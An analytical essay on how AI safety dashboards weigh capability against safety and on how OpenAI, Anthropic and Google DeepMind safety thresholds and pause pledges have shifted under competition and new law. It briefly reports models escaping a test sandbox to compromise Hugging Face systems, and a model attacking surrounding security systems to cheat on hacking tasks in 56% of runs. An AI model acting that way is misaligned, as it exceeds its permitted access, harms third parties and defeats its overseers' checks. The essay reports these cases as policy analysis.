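The formula penalises capability even when a model behaves perfectly. If G's safety score were 100, its total at $w=0.5$ would be 63.2, still below H's. The earlier net-benefit formula multiplies capability by the failure rate, so a model that never fails does no damage however capable it is. At their actual failure rates, G's expected damage is 60 × 0.15 = 9 and H's is 20 × 0.40 = 8, almost a tie. The dashboard's harsher treatment is defensible if tests miss many failures, or if someone might steal a model and strip out its safeguards, because capability is then a danger even in a model that tests well. But at $w=1$ the score ignores behaviour, so two equally capable models tie even if one is much less safe.

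The capability figure, from the Intelligence Index, is only a rough guide to danger, because a model could improve at office work without getting better at helping someone poison people. However, Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.81 to −0.88 between general capability and WMDP scores, where a higher score means less hazardous knowledge. This suggests that capability and hazardous knowledge have moved together. The dashboard displays WMDP results but leaves them out of the grades, which at least avoids penalising the same knowledge twice.

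### Average and worst-case results on the dashboard

The safety score has two versions. The pipeline varies each test item without, in principle, changing the harm. It paraphrases the request, makes it more or less formal, reframes it, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request in a realistic work scenario with documents and a conversation history. The average version is the mean of all the resulting scores, while the worst-case version is the mean of the lowest score for each item.

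All 18 models score lower in the worst case than on average, by between 15 and 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 falls least, from 87.9 to 73.1. Llama 3.1 8B falls most, from 72.4 to 35.8, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has almost the same average, falls only to 50.3. The same three models lead on both measures, and no model moves more than two places in the ranking.

Part of the fall is arithmetic. If a model passed each of five versions of an item 80% of the time, independently, it would average 80% but pass all five only 33% of the time. The 33% figure is relevant to a determined attacker who can keep rewording a request, and the 80% figure to an ordinary user who asks once.

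Some of the lowest scores may also come from altered items that no longer test the same harm. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the same harm, but that only half of the reworded manipulation items did. This problem can affect the worst-case score more than the average, because a single distorted item can set the lowest score.

### Stating how capability counts

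An index has to state whether capability raises a model's score, lowers it or has no effect, because the right choice depends on the reader's purpose. A buyer has good reason to count capability as a merit, since buyers pay for usefulness. An index that counts it this way should also publish how strongly each safety metric correlates with capability, so that the buyer can tell whether "50% safety" adds any information to the capability results.

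A regulator deciding which models to examine first has good reason to count capability as a hazard, but it can do so without folding capability into a score. The European Commission's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the EU's AI Act, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. If the two remain separate conditions, a very capable model can draw scrutiny whatever its refusal rate, and nobody has to decide how many points of safety make up for a point of capability. A score that penalises capability would also be a poor target for developers. At $w=0.5$, G's developer could raise G's score more by making the model a point worse at coding and science than by making it a point safer.

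A safety score that leaves out capability suits readers who want to know which developers do the most to prevent harm, and people who bear the risks without using the models. An evaluator could go further and adjust safety scores for capability, as Wang and colleagues did, but the adjusted scores only show how safe a model is relative to what its capability predicts. A highly capable model that knows slightly less about pathogens than predicted would get a good adjusted score, although it might still be among the most dangerous models. Comparing unadjusted safety scores among models of similar capability avoids this problem and would still show the gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

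The index needs a plain label, because the direction of the scale isn't obvious from a grade. In a survey of 21 people who tried the European dashboard, 20 said they understood whether a higher score was better, 14 how the dashboard sets its capability weights, and only 10 what the score does not represent.

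## Whether company safety thresholds hold under competition

Leading AI companies have also set safety floors for themselves in their published frameworks for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The best-known frameworks set danger thresholds. Once a model crosses a threshold in one area, for example by being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards, no matter how well the model writes code or how harmless it is in other areas.

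Under such a safety threshold, a company may release a model with a dangerous capability, such as the ability to explain how to make a pathogen, if safeguards reliably stop the model from using it. The model's usefulness can't make up for the danger. But the company writes the threshold it has to obey, and delaying a release gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

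OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to rating its models from low to critical in four areas, both before and after adding safeguards. In effect, the riskiest area set the limits on release and development for the whole model. Suppose a model rated high for cybersecurity and low in the other three areas. If low counts as 1 and critical as 4, its average is 1.5, but OpenAI could not release it until safeguards lowered the cybersecurity rating to medium.

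OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, replaced most of this scheme.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower in every area, after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
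| Condition for further development | High or lower in every area, after safeguards | At critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

Fortune (2025) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The medium limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so under either version of its framework OpenAI could release a model with a dangerous capability if it controlled the danger well enough. But the 2023 version described how low the remaining risk had to be, whereas the new wording, "sufficiently minimize", leaves that to the company's judgement. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found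 the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards rarely say how sure OpenAI must be that they work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Between 2023 and 2025, the capability needed to count as critical fell for cybersecurity and rose for weapons. In 2023, one way for a model to count as critical for cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems. For weapons, the 2023 critical level included any model that would let anyone make a known weapon. The 2025 critical level covers only new threats and fully automated production. Helping novices with known weapons now counts as high, which doesn't trigger a halt.

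OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure people in the thousands, or cause economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It handles persuasion through its usage policies instead.

Under both versions, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. The Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove that power.

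### The rival clause

OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals allows it to lower its own safety requirements only after confirming that another developer has released a high or critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 99% of attacks, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 90%. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its requirement to just above 90%, so its minimum would depend on the least careful company able to build such a model.

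The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. This is the same weakest-link reasoning that supports a common floor for the whole industry, but here it justifies a lower floor for one company. It works if every attacker who could break OpenAI's model could also break the rival's. If the models have different weaknesses, each new release gives attackers another chance. When a given attacker has an independent probability $p$ of breaking each of $n$ models, the chance of breaking at least one is

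$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.1$, the chance is 10% with one model, 19% with two and 41% with five. The fifth model adds less than seven percentage points, so its developer could call its contribution small even though the total has quadrupled. The condition about overall risk would prevent this if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

### The first model at the critical level

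OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which its models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold has the same weakness, since it triggers safeguards only if the company notices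 that a model has crossed it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. The largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

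The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and, at first, to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these limits also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses, as OpenAI acknowledged. The company therefore gave up some usefulness for safety, as a floor should require. It also didn't invoke the rival clause in its account of the release.

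The text of the threshold was less firm. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the halt can end as soon as OpenAI decides that it has done so. Some training of Astra nevertheless continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that in August it had only failed to rule out the critical level, and that it was specifying safeguards as training continued. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, and on 1 September it was applying the same definition of critical that it had published in April 2025.

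OpenAI published some evidence for its decision. In its tests of attempts to get round refusals on cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would get past Astra's refusals about 36% of the time, though separate classifiers and monitoring might catch the attack. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't state in its announcement what result would have been too poor for release.

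*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the company's preparedness team as disbanded in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. If a model's capabilities required safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company had to stop. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

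This commitment was stricter than a limit on release because it also covered training. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it private still risks theft or an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps that appendix.

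Anthropic's new policy gives up a fixed response in exchange for more disclosure. Outsiders may learn more about the risks, but they have less of a rule to hold the company to than under the old policy, when they could ask whether Anthropic had crossed a level and whether it had stopped. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that commits it to outside audits, and asks it to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones.

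Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024, according to its version history. The latest, version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. It identifies capability levels that could cause severe harm and requires plans for dealing with each. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly only after a designated internal body has reviewed and approved a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is under control.

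A safety threshold works as a veto only if the body applying it can refuse a release. The Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which internal body could halt a release without the agreement of the company's executives. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a higher security standard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But it calls the new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

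### The weakened pledges and the companies' reasons

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Its reviewers said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks generally.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This affects how much weight to give the panel's harsh tone, but readers can check much of the finding by comparing the old documents with the new ones. "Voided" describes Anthropic's pledge fairly well, but "weakened" is more accurate for OpenAI's because the 2025 framework still requires a halt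 at the critical level.

Anthropic's announcement (Anthropic, 2026) presents version 3.0 as the result of more than two years of learning what worked and what didn't. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company was more direct and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

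OpenAI says it added the rival clause because another company's careless release would raise the level of risk in the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its work. In August 2026 it gave a different reason for the next revision, saying that its models' capabilities now required a broader approach than the existing framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that pacing development will take both collective action by the leading developers and government intervention.

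Similarly, Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind expects its security measures to deliver their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. The institute's summary quotes no reason from Meta, and its recommendations for Meta don't mention pausing.

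Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all endorsed some form of joint pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that all of these proposals require well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop together under terms that outsiders could verify. It also notes that no company has committed to going first. If each company will pause only after the others have, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a joint pause to a race.

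### Competition or better evidence

On one reading, competition has turned the thresholds back into trade-offs between safety and capability. A company accepts a fixed limit while its models are far from it. When they get close, the company finds that it would lose customers, staff and influence by stopping, so it rewrites the rule. A capability gain still doesn't formally offset a safety failure, but the fear of losing a lead in capability makes the company require less safety, which has much the same effect.

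According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers believe that Anthropic broke its commitments when it changed the policy, and some conclude that safety promises by AI companies are worthless. Thezvi thinks that blaming competitive pressure alone oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong.

The other reading is that the companies set fixed thresholds before anyone had the evidence to set them well. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its levels were "speculative" and that it would keep refining them. A company that learns a threshold is in the wrong place should move it, because leaving it there would make the framework less safe in some areas and needlessly strict in others. OpenAI's stricter definition of critical cybersecurity capability and Google DeepMind's higher security standard fit this reading, because a company that cared only about keeping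 up with competitors would have had little reason to adopt either.

The timing of a revision often can't show whether a company changed its safety rules because of competition or because it learned more about the risk. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, and by June its models were approaching the high threshold for biology. Pressure to loosen a rule is strongest when a model gets close to the threshold, but that is also when the company learns most about what the threshold means. Changes that follow a rival's launch, with no new finding about risk, would be better evidence of competition.

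A company that revises a threshold because of evidence should also publish that evidence. If it raises a threshold because tests showed that a capability was less dangerous than it had feared, outside experts can then check whether the tests support the new level. Across many revisions, honest corrections should make some rules stricter and others looser. Competition should mostly loosen the rules that burden companies most, especially those on stopping, while easier rules on documents and reporting get stricter. So far, changes to pause pledges look more like the effect of competition, and changes to definitions of dangerous capability look more like honest corrections.

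Records of overruled advice would also help. If OpenAI's advisory group recommended a delay and the leadership refused because a rival was about to launch, that would be strong evidence for the first reading. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's advice and the decisions, but employees can see far more of these records than the public can.

The clearest test of why companies dropped their pledges would be a law that imposed the same limit on every serious competitor. Companies that dropped them because of competition would likely accept a fixed rule about when to stop, while those that think fixed thresholds are a poor way to manage risk would likely keep objecting. Their current calls for joint action are consistent with competition being the reason, but commit them to little until someone proposes a specific rule.

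The evidence differs by company. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for its change, so it was at least part of the cause. OpenAI added a clause about rivals in 2025, but in 2026 it delayed a valuable model without any assurance that rivals would wait. The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because it lasted weeks and much of it followed an accident that OpenAI had to deal with anyway. Google DeepMind was clearly concerned about acting alone, but it is unclear whether that concern caused its change. There is too little evidence to judge Meta.

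### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes published thresholds partly enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

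SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require a pause. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalises a company that ignores its threshold more readily than one that lowers it. Vague wording also makes a violation harder to prove, since an official can check a promise to keep a failure rate below 1% much more easily than a promise to minimise risk sufficiently.

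A company can also choose which of its documents carries legal weight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the company's legal obligations. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and goes beyond the law in places. The Preparedness Framework's promise to halt at the critical level may therefore be harder to enforce than the commitments in the legal document, although California also prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

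New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering their thresholds, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have set a legal minimum by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

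The European Union's code of practice, the basis for the dashboard that penalises capability, goes further on what counts as acceptable risk. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must define criteria for each systemic risk it identifies, usually as tiers of capability. It must then decide, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it commits to proceed only if they all are. Good results on cyberattacks therefore can't make up for an unacceptable biological risk, and several risks that are acceptable separately could still be unacceptable together. The criteria include no procedure for weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

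Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The AI Act binds every developer that sells the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not it signs the code. The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, each signatory proposes and justifies its own risk tiers. A company that can't count a model's usefulness when judging a risk may still consider usefulness when deciding how high to set its tiers, and the Commission would have to challenge the company's justification to prevent that.
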